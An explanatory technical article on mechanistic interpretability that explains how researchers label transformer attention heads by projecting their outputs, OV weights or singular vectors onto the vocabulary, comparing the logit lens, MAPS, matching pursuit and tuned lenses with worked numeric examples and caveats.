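# Labelling attention heads from their top-k vocabulary projections with several language models

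## Attention heads, the residual stream and the vocabulary

An attention head is one of many small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. At each word of a text, a head collects information from that word and the ones before it, then adds a vector, a long list of numbers, to the model's working state. Training sets a head's weights, and nobody decides in advance what the head will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks, work out its role afterwards.

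A quick way to get a clue about what an attention head does is to multiply its vector by the matrix the model uses to predict the next word. This gives a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring entries often have something in common. A person can read ten of them and write a label such as "words for cities". Since a model may have a thousand heads or more, researchers often ask another language model to label the lists. How useful a label is depends on what the vector is and why the multiplication makes sense.

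### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The fixed set of all tokens is the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000, including 28,000 that Meta added for languages other than English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a line. The same word can therefore appear several times in a ranking, with and without its space or capital letter.

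The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. In the largest GPT-2 that vector has 1,600 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every head and feed-forward layer adds its output. (Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, transform each position by itself. Only attention moves information from one position to another.) A layer has two steps, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write in essentially this form:

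x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues, then at Anthropic, saw hints that some heads and neurons cancel earlier contributions in this way.

The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final vector is a sum of contributions, but that later layers compute theirs non-linearly from a stream containing the earlier ones. Changing an early contribution therefore changes the later ones too, so calling this structure linear, as people often do, claims too much. We can safely split up the sum after a run has finished, but that is not enough to predict what the model would do with one term missing.

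Some models also no longer use a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent model family, describes a design that makes the stream several times wider and mixes its parts between layers with learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models, then adapts a few of them. Llama 3, a standard dense transformer, has a single stream.

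### Where a head reads and what it writes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its attention heads. The original model had eight heads per layer. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The largest has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in total.

An attention head first computes how much to read from each available position. It multiplies the residual vector at the current position by its query weights to get a short vector called the query, and multiplies the vector at each available position by its key weights to get a key. Each position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies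 each position's residual vector by its value weights and averages the resulting values according to the attention weights. This average is also short, with 64 numbers in the original transformer compared with 512 in the stream. Multiplying it by the output weights produces a vector of the stream's full width.

Elhage and colleagues collapsed all this into one line. With Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight from position i to position j, V for the value weights and O for the output weights, the head adds to position i the vector

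hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

The query and key weights affect the head's output only through A. The product OV, called the OV matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. If two later positions attend equally strongly to the same earlier position, the head adds the same vector from it to both. "Read" and "write", the field's usual words for these operations, mean only multiplying and adding.

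The formula has two consequences for naming heads. First, the vector a head writes on a given prompt depends on both stages, so a head whose OV matrix turns country names into something interesting will still write something uninformative if it attends to a comma. Second, everything a head writes passes through those 64 numbers (128 in many models), so the head can write to only a small part of the residual stream's space.

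In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each group of four heads shares one set of key and value weights. Each head still has its own query and output weights, and therefore its own OV matrix.

### Why one can look at a single head

In the original description of attention, Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the short results of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. This multiplication gives a single output for the whole layer and seems to merge the heads, so the description does not obviously allow for a separate vector per head.

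They do not. Call the short results r₁ to rₙ, and cut the large matrix into blocks of columns O₁ to Oₙ, one block for each head. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication, each block touches only its own head's result:

[O₁ O₂ … Oₙ] · [r₁; r₂; …; rₙ] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + Oₙrₙ

Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 2 and 3, the stream is two numbers wide, and the blocks are O₁ = (1, 4) and O₂ = (0, 1). The joint multiplication gives (2·1 + 3·0, 2·4 + 3·1) = (2, 11). With separate multiplications, the first head adds (2, 8) and the second adds (0, 3), which also makes (2, 11). Elhage and colleagues used this block argument to treat heads as independent and additive, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) includes the same equality in its definition of multi-head attention. Programmers prefer the joint version because one big multiplication runs faster.

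The equality is exact for every prompt, so a researcher can isolate and study the vector that one head contributed. That vector can still depend on the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues' best-known finding concerns induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In the small models they studied, these heads could find the right place only because a head in the layer below had already added information about the preceding token to each position.

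### From the stream to words

After the last layer, the model turns the final residual vector into a prediction using the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the final residual vector is that token's score, called its logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The softmax preserves order, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable.

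Matrix multiplication distributes over addition. If the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and feed-forward layers, each token's logit is therefore a sum of contributions from these parts, including a positive or negative contribution from every head.

Before the unembedding, the model normalises the vector. In GPT-2 this means subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned bias. The bias adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text, as the formula in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows. Many newer models only divide by the root mean square and apply the gain. Only the division makes it hard to separate the components' contributions, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. But at a given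 position the divisor is the same for all components, so researchers run the model, record it and treat it as a constant. This doesn't change the ranking of heads within one prediction, but *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) cautions that the sizes of contributions are harder to compare across predictions.

With the number fixed, the accounts balance. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn from examples in the prompt to sort sentences under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". For the difference between the logits of two labels y and y′ they write

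logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where e is the embedding, the aᵢ are the head outputs, the mₗ are the feed-forward outputs, ρ is the root mean square of the final vector, and w is the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, scaled by the gain. They computed the right-hand side from the recorded parts and compared it with the model's own answer. The mean error was 0.045 nats (units of natural-log probability) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

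This method can show whether a component raises or lowers a word's logit, as well as by how much. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies it to prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, the feed-forward network in layer 27 added 12.4 to the word's logit when the model used the word anyway, and attention subtracted 0.8. When the model complied, the feed-forward network added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2.

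An exact sum can still mislead about where information originates, because it credits whichever component wrote last. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that attention in layers 30 to 35 supplied 0.66 nats of an average 0.68-nat margin in favour of the right label, yet the information came from earlier layers. When they replaced the outputs of just twenty heads with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, the margin moved by about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. Only about a third of that effect reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later heads and feed-forward layers.

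### The logit lens

A language model uses its unembedding matrix to decode the final vector of the residual stream. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the network ended there. Nostalgebraist did this after each of the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 and printed the top token.

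The results made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses of the right part of speech. A decent guess appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers refined it. Given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the model first continued "an aut" with "oreceptor" and only later with "oregressive". After "model with 175", it predicted "million" and finally a comma (the true next word was "billion"). The intermediate vectors almost never decoded to the input token, which nostalgebraist had not expected. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers.

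It is not obvious that the lens should work. Nostalgebraist points out that a network could compute the same function as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, in which case the lens would return rubbish. The post offers two reasons why training tends not to produce such a network. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so it is easiest to keep using the same coordinates. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect the lens to work fairly well, but they don't guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that only the final vector has a fixed linear relation to the logits, so whether the lens works at earlier layers has to be judged by its results. Nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" because the method shows only some of what is in the activations.

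The 2020 post looked at the accumulated stream at whole layers. Because a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' vectors, the same multiplication also works on one head's vector. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used it on prompts that contradict what a model has memorised, such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model with 384 heads, they computed how much each head favoured "Warsaw" over "London". Head 7 in layer 15 stood out for promoting the memorised answer. When they multiplied that head's value vector by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%, across nearly 63,000 country–city pairs. This is good evidence that the head matters for this task, though they add in a footnote that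 it may have other functions.

### From a vector to a claim

Yu and colleagues knew beforehand which two words to compare. Labelling starts without that knowledge and takes whatever comes out on top. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and projected the outputs of its heads onto the vocabulary. For head 25 in layer 16 the top five tokens were:

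| Rank | Token |
|---|---|
| 1 | " cities" |
| 2 | " Cities" |
| 3 | "城市" (Chinese for "city") |
| 4 | " towns" |
| 5 | "cities" |

The words describe the kind of thing the prompt asks for and do not include "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues call heads with such lists lexical task heads. Almost anyone would label this head "cities" and might add that the model has a head for the concept of a city.

That conclusion requires going from the head's vector to its projection, then to a top-k list (the k tokens with the highest scores), a label, and finally a claim about the head. Each step can fail separately. The vector comes from one position in one prompt, and on a question about who makes a car, the same head's list fills with words for "company". The projection treats a vector from layer 16 as if it went straight to the output, although half of the network has yet to act on it. The list shows only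 five of about 128,000 tokens, and three of the five are spellings of one English word. Several labels fit the list, since "cities", "plural nouns for settlements" and "the answer should be a city" cover these five tokens about equally well. Even if a label describes its list perfectly, the claim about the head can be false, because the later layers may not use what the tokens have in common.

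## Ways to project a head onto the vocabulary

The list headed by " cities" came from a single output vector of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on one prompt. Researchers can also project a head's weights without running the model, or look for a few tokens that together account for its outputs on many prompts. The four main procedures often give different lists for the same head because each measures something different about it.

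Most papers on the subject write vectors as rows, so matrices appear in the order they act. In that notation, a head that attends only to a position with residual vector x writes xW_VO, where W_VO is the OV matrix. If y is a head's output and U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token, then yU contains one score per token.

### Projecting the output on a prompt

The most direct procedure is to run the model on a text, record the vector y that the head adds at a chosen position, and sort the tokens by

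scores = yU

The result shows which logits the head raised most at that position, ignoring anything later layers did with the vector. To find out what heads write in response to a given word, Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, put the word at the end of short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded y there. They did not feed in the word alone because heads tend to attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is. In a second version, they made each head attend only to the word, which removes any information the head would have taken from the rest of the prompt.

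A head's short result (64 numbers in GPT-2) has to be multiplied by the output weights, which bring it to the model's full width, before its projection onto the vocabulary is readable. Katz and Belinkov (2023) found this in *VISIT*, using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answered correctly. They compared each head's 50 highest-scoring tokens with those of its attention layer, the whole block and the model's final output. When they padded the short result with zeros and projected it directly, the lists were unrelated. When they included the output weights, the lists overlapped, and the overlap grew with depth before dropping somewhat in the last layers.

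For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has five tokens, and the head writes y = (2, 0.5, 1).

| Token | Its direction in U | Raw score | Length of direction | Score ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | (0, 0, 3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| city | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| cities | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 1.95 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| town | (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.85 | 0.83 | 2.23 |
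| Tokyo | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.88 |

The comma has the highest raw score, although y points mostly towards the three settlement words. The comma's vector is long, so even a modest component of y along it gives a large dot product. Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector changes the order to town, cities, city, comma, Tokyo. The raw scores, which the model uses, rank tokens by how much y raises their logits. The divided scores rank them by how closely their directions match that of y. (Dividing by the length of y as well would give the cosine of the angle between the vectors without changing the order.) Someone who wants to name the head's theme may prefer the divided scores, but the top token is then not necessarily the one the head promotes most.

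The list for a head can also lack the word that its layer promotes. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", Katz and Belinkov found an attention layer in GPT-2 that raised the logit-lens probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The top tokens of its two largest heads were "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities", but the sum of the two heads favoured "Tokyo".

### Projecting the weights for every pair of tokens

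Prompts are slow to run and cover only what the researcher thought of. The second procedure needs none. Elhage and colleagues derived it for models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, where a head's direct effect on the logits is its attention weights multiplied by a fixed table with one row and one column per token:

M = E · W_VO · U

E is the embedding matrix, with one row per token. The entry of M for source token s and target token t is the amount by which the head raises t's logit if it attends only to s. Each row of M is therefore a projection like yU, but of the output the head would produce if it attended only to one bare token embedding.

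M does not show which tokens the head attends to or where it writes. Elhage and colleagues point out a consequence of this in their one-layer models. If a head makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever it attends to "keep", it helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries for a single head. With Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, it has about 16 billion. Storing all of M is unnecessary, since a row takes little computation. Multiplying the token's embedding by the value weights gives 64 or 128 numbers, which are then multiplied by the product of the output weights and U. But M is still too large for anyone to read in full. Elhage and colleagues tried to summarise it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits,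 which is roughly what copying means. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They add that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to deep models and to all of a transformer's weights. They worked mostly with GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so that U is E turned on its side (Eᵀ). Take a residual vector x, whose token scores are xEᵀ. If E′ is any matrix that undoes Eᵀ, so that EᵀE′ is the identity, then x = (xEᵀ)E′, and the scores of the head's output are

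xW_VOEᵀ = (xEᵀ) · (E′W_VOEᵀ)

The bracketed expression on the right maps one set of token scores to another. In this sense the head operates on vocabulary items at any layer, even though the model never computes those intermediate scores.

The textbook choice for E′ is the pseudo-inverse. Dar and colleagues use E instead, which gives the same M as before but makes the equation only approximate. They chose E because people read only the top k entries of a projection, and under the pseudo-inverse those entries represented the whole vector poorly. With E, they represented it reasonably well in GPT-2 medium.

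#### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva built MAPS ("Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), a general method based on M that can start from a relation or from a head.

To look for a relation, such as country to capital, the researchers collect pairs like (France, Paris) and compute the share whose target has one of the k highest scores in the source's row. They set k to 10 for most relations in models with about 50,000 tokens and to 25 in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more spellings of each word. A head counts as implementing the relation if the share reaches 15%. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones almost never reach this threshold. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 real heads, and in the other five models no random matrices did. Heads can also suppress words, so the researchers run the same test on the k lowest scores in each row.

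Starting from a head is harder, because there is no list of pairs to check. Dar and colleagues had taken the largest entries in M. Elhelo and Geva object that these entries favour tokens with long embeddings and may all come from a few rows, or even one. They first pick the source tokens on which the head acts most strongly, using the ratio

σ(s) = ‖eₛW_VO‖ / ‖eₛ‖

where eₛ is the token's embedding and the double bars mean length. Say a comma's embedding has length 8 and the head turns it into an output of length 2, while "France" has length 0.5 and gives an output of length 1. The comma produces the larger output, but its ratio is 0.25 and that of "France" is 2, so the method selects "France". In their pipeline Elhelo and Geva take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the five top targets for each, and pass the 150 pairs to a language model for labelling.

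In GPT-2 XL, choosing mappings by the ratio gave almost entirely different results from taking the largest entries of M. The average overlap between the two sets was 0.01, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical sets. The pairs also carry information that a plain token list lacks. For example, one head mapped days to months, months to years and years to decades. Someone who saw only the targets would label it "periods of time" and miss that it maps each period to a longer one.

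The ratio corrects only for the length of the source embedding. Raw scores still determine the order of targets within a row, so a target with a long vector, like the comma in the example above, can rank first for every source token. The ratio also doesn't account for attention, and a head may never attend to the tokens with the highest ratios.

How well M predicts what heads write on real text depends on the relation. In Llama-3.1 8B, Elhelo and Geva correlated the heads' relation scores from M with the same scores computed from yU on prompts. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but 0.36 for giving the last letter of a word. The last-letter correlation rose to 0.67 when they made the heads attend only to the word itself, so some of the mismatch comes from attention to the rest of the prompt.

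### Projecting the singular vectors

M can have hundreds of good rows for one head. A more compact option, in use since 2022, is to split the OV matrix into independent channels first and project those. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for a head gives

xW_VO = Σᵢ sᵢ (x · rᵢ) wᵢ

Each term takes the component of the input along a direction rᵢ, multiplies it by a strength sᵢ, and writes the result along a direction wᵢ. The rᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the wᵢ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and describes the rᵢ as the directions the head reads from and the wᵢ as the directions it writes to. The number of terms is at most the width of the head's short result, which is 64 in GPT-2, and researchers usually look at the strongest ones. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) multiplies each wᵢ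 by the unembedding matrix to list the tokens it promotes.

This shows which kinds of output the head's weights amplify most for inputs of equal length. But a channel can have the largest strength in the head and still contribute almost nothing if residual vectors rarely have a component along its rᵢ.

The signs in the decomposition are arbitrary, because replacing rᵢ and wᵢ with −rᵢ and −wᵢ leaves the product unchanged. An input x with a positive component along rᵢ raises the tokens at the top of the list, and one with a negative component raises those at the bottom. Both ends of each list therefore need to be read, and they may deserve separate labels. *Traveling Words* (2023) projects both the input and output directions and reads both signs of each. In the model it studied, most heads in layer 11 gave readable lists, including one about jobs and industries, but only one head in layer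 5 and none in layer 0 did.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, treat the positive and negative ends of each direction as separate features throughout. They collect text that activates each end and have a language model describe it, rather than projecting the direction onto the vocabulary. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, the negative end of the strongest value direction responded to Christmas, and the negative end of the next strongest responded to Halloween and pumpkin spice. The same head's strongest query direction responded to phrases like "from" followed by a place, which are unrelated to holidays, so a single label for the head would leave something out. *Beyond Components* also reports separate computations inside single heads when it splits them along singular directions.

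Singular vectors may not be the right units, because they must be at right angles to one another, while the directions a model uses for related meanings need not be. (In the example, city and cities are far from perpendicular.) Also, when two channels have equal strength, their directions are not unique. Suppose a head has one channel that writes (1, 0, 0) and another that writes (0, 1, 0), both with strength 2. The first gives a list led by city and the second a list led by Tokyo. But (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), with their input directions rotated to match, describe the same matrix, and the first of these gives a list with cities and Tokyo tied at the top. If the strengths are close but not equal, a small change to the weights can switch one description for the other. Cho and colleagues themselves caution that a singular vector may mix several meanings, and that one meaning may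 be spread over several vectors.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It argues that, under some conditions, training aligns a head's singular vectors with the features the head uses, up to the head's number of dimensions, and shows this in a toy model. The argument is about the matrix that sets the attention scores, so it is at most suggestive for the OV matrix.

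Dar and colleagues had split heads differently, into "subheads". Each of the 64 numbers in the short result goes with one column of value weights and one row of output weights, and they project those columns and rows directly. This is simpler, but the subheads are not unique. We could apply any rotation to the short result and undo it in the output weights without changing what the head computes, but the subheads would then give different lists. Singular vectors avoid this problem as long as the strengths differ.

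Comparing such lists across papers also requires knowing which side of the head was projected. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) writes the product as W_OW_V = USV and unembeds the rows of V to find the tokens "most encoded by the head". The order of multiplication suggests that vectors are columns, in which case V holds the directions the head reads from. With row vectors and the product reversed, the formula would look the same, but V would hold the directions the head writes to, and only those show what the head promotes.

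### Fitting many outputs at once

The remaining procedure goes back to running the model, but treats the outputs from many prompts as one set of data. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, stack a head's outputs on n prompts into a matrix H with n rows, and ask which small set of unembedding directions can best rebuild all of them together:

H ≈ C · D

D is the unembedding matrix with one row per token, and C holds the coefficients, which are zero except for the few tokens chosen. Trying every combination of tokens is impossible, so they use a greedy method from signal processing, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit:

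1. Start with the remainder R equal to H.
2. For every token, take the dot product of its direction with each row of R, and add up the absolute values. Choose the token with the largest sum.
3. Find the coefficients for all the tokens chosen so far that bring C · D as close as possible to H, by least squares.
4. Set R to the difference between H and this reconstruction, and return to step 2 until there are enough tokens.

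With only one output, the first pass through step 2 computes the same dot products as yU, which is why Basile and colleagues describe the logit lens as a single step of matching pursuit on one example. However, pursuit ranks by absolute value, so it can pick a token whose logit the head lowers. The methods differ more after the first pass, because a top-k list takes all k tokens from one set of scores, while pursuit takes one token, removes what that token explains, and scores the rest again.

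In the example with y = (2, 0.5, 1), pursuit first picks the comma, with a score of 3. Subtracting the best multiple of (0, 0, 3) leaves (2, 0.5, 0). The new scores are 2 for city, 1.95 for cities, 1.65 for town and 0.9 for Tokyo, so pursuit picks city next. Subtracting the best multiple of city's direction leaves (0, 0.5, 0). Tokyo now scores 0.5 and cities only 0.15, because removing city also removed most of what cities matched. Pursuit therefore returns comma, city and Tokyo, while the plain projection returned comma, city and cities. If every direction were first scaled to length 1, as is usual in signal processing, the order would be town, comma, Tokyo.

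Basile and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. They averaged each head's output over the tokens of a question before fitting. For comparison, they took the top five logit-lens tokens for each question and kept the five that came up most often across all questions. The first column gives their names for the heads.

| Head | Matching pursuit | Logit lens, most frequent |
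|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 ("Politics") | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 ("Nationality") | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 ("Months") | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 ("Numbers") | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

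The pursuit lists are less repetitive, and three of the four are easier to name. Basile and colleagues picked these heads as illustrations, so the table does not show how often the method helps. The first row shows that a head's label can depend on the projection method. Both lists describe the same head on the same dataset, but "politics" is a fair name for the left-hand list, while most people would label the right-hand one "the pandemic".

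The procedure finds the few tokens that account for most of what the head writes over a whole dataset. A different dataset could give different tokens. The list also doesn't show signs, because step 2 uses absolute values and the coefficients in step 3 can be negative. A word may appear because the head raises it on some prompts and lowers it on others.

Basile and colleagues also use the method in reverse, to find heads for a given concept. They restrict D to the words for, say, colours or countries, run the fit, and rank heads by the share of their variance that those words explain. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a head writes those words. In the example, 5 × town − 2 × city equals (2, 0.5, 1) exactly, so two words for settlements explain the whole output, including its comma component. Real vectors have thousands of entries, which makes a perfect fit much less likely, but longer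 word lists and more steps always raise the share. Basile and colleagues typically ran 50 steps, and checked their chosen heads by intervening on them.

### Choices that change the list

Two researchers can use the same procedure on the same head and still get different lists, because the formulas leave several details open.

**Final normalisation.** Many researchers, including Katz and Belinkov, apply the model's final normalisation to the head's vector before projecting it. Dar and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it changes only a vector's size and not its direction. That is true of the division, but the other parts of GPT-2's layer norm do change the direction. For example, the mean of (2, 0.5, 1) is 1.17, and subtracting it from each entry gives (0.83, −0.67, −0.17). The order is now city, town, cities, with Tokyo and the comma, which was first, tied for last. A learned gain that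 halves the third entry moves the comma only from first to fourth. With thousands of entries instead of three, subtracting the mean usually matters less. Elhage and colleagues avoid the problem by merging these fixed operations into the neighbouring weights, so that they ignore only the division.

**Bias terms.** The division can change the ranking once a researcher includes the bias from GPT-2's final layer norm. Suppose the bias is (0, 1.2, 0). Adding this directly to y moves Tokyo up to third place, behind the comma and cities. But a head's output is often small compared with the whole stream. If we first divide y by 10, as we might with the divisor recorded from the full run, Tokyo comes first with 1.29 and the comma falls to 0.30. The list then mainly reflects the bias, and would look much the same for any head with a small output. The simplest fix is to leave the bias out, since it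 doesn't come from the head.

In some models, attention heads have a bias on their values. Because attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. Elhelo and Geva include it when they run prompts but leave it out of M, so the two calculations measure slightly different things. Neither calculation includes the bias on the output weights, which belongs to the whole attention layer.

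**Centring the unembedding matrix.** Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the model's probabilities. Researchers can therefore subtract the average token direction from every column of U, so that each score measures how much more the head favours a token than the average one. Centring alone never changes the order within a list, but it can when the columns are also divided by their lengths. In the example, the average direction is (0.58, 0.28, 0.64). Subtracting it and dividing by the new lengths gives the order comma, city, cities, town, Tokyo, with the comma first again. Centring can also change which tokens matching pursuit selects and, because it shifts each row of M by a different amount, which entries are largest across the whole matrix.

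**Tied or untied embeddings.** GPT-2 uses one matrix, E, for both embedding and unembedding, so Dar and colleagues could project everything with it. For models that learn a separate unembedding matrix, U, Elhelo and Geva follow Elhage and colleagues in using E for the source tokens and U for the targets. Embedding and unembedding serve different purposes even in a model that ties them. Elhage and colleagues note that unembedding should not just undo embedding, because a model that did only these two steps would then predict that every word repeats. The direct path from embedding to unembedding instead helps to predict common next words, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Projecting outputs with E in an untied model finds tokens whose input vectors resemble the output, which may not be the tokens whose logits the head raises.

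**Token embeddings as head inputs.** M uses a bare token embedding as the head's input, but only heads in the first layer receive anything close to that. Even there, the model normalises the vector first, which can change its projection onto the vocabulary. When Katz and Belinkov applied the logit lens before and after the normalisation that precedes an attention layer in GPT-2 medium, function words such as "the" and "a" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" gained probability.

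By the second layer, a feed-forward layer has also changed every position. Elhelo and Geva therefore pass the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer, with its normalisation, before multiplying by W_VO. They take this extra step from earlier work on particular heads. They skip it for heads in the first layer, which come before that feed-forward layer, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where they "observed better results" without it. This is a sensible way to get a working tool, but it means they chose the definition of M for each model partly by how good the output looked. A difference between the lists of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B could therefore come from the models or from this step.

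## What a projection shows about a head, and what it misses

All the procedures for projecting a head end with a multiplication by the unembedding matrix U. Inferring the head's function from the resulting list requires three assumptions, each of which is true of only some heads. The first is that the head writes its vector in the same coordinates as the final layer, so that a direction that represents "city" in layer 16 still represents it at the end of the network. The second is that the vector affects the output directly, not through later layers. The third is that the head's effect lies in the words it promotes, not in the words it suppresses or in where it makes later heads attend.

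### Shared coordinates

Apart from normalisation, a head's output y adds yU directly to the logits, whichever layer the head is in. In this sense, its coordinates always match those of the unembedding matrix U.

However, later layers read the stream with their own weights, not with U. A head in layer 3 might write "France" along a direction that later layers can easily detect but that doesn't point towards any particular token. Its projection would then correctly rank a set of small, accidental effects, and "France" might not be near the top.

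In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) use the term representational drift for this tendency to represent the same feature differently at different layers. They looked for it in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of the residual vectors, which record how the entries vary together, for every pair of layers. Two entries with very large variance, which appear in layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. With those entries removed, the matrices were steadily less alike the further apart the layers were. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, which the logit lens uses as its standard.

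How much this matters depends on the model. The logit lens gave readable guesses from the middle layers of GPT-2. On the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer in the calculation. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

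They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens. They compared its average probabilities over many texts with the average of the model's real predictions, and for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the bias probably comes from the constant amounts that later layers add and the lens leaves out. That part would not affect one head's share of the logits, but the drift does affect how we read that share.

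A head's full-width output is a vector in the residual stream, where Zhang and colleagues judge that the assumption of shared coordinates often holds. They judge that it holds less reliably for vectors inside an attention or feed-forward layer, such as the shorter vector a head produces before the output weights are applied.

### Lenses that correct for drift

If the coordinates change from layer to layer, one remedy is to translate a vector before projecting it. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does this with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer. Leaving out the normalisation, the scores for a residual vector h are

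scores = (hA + b) · U

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and b approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens (A is the identity and b is zero) and adjusts both, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting predictions were better than the logit lens's in every model family tested, and the directions that most influenced them tended to influence the model's predictions too.

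Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on the whole residual stream. Its matrix A could still be applied to a single head's output, leaving out the bias b because it doesn't come from the head. But A is trained to use any regularity that helps predict the final answer. If words for "city" at layer 16 are usually followed by a city's name in the final answer, A may learn to turn those words into the name, and the head's list will then contain an answer that the head did not supply.

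In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) went further and trained a separate lens for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each lens is a full matrix that replaces U and maps the head's output to the vocabulary. A lens has about 38 million parameters, so all 144 have about 5.5 billion, many times more than GPT-2 small itself. Training adjusts each lens until the scores it computes from that one head match the model's final output.

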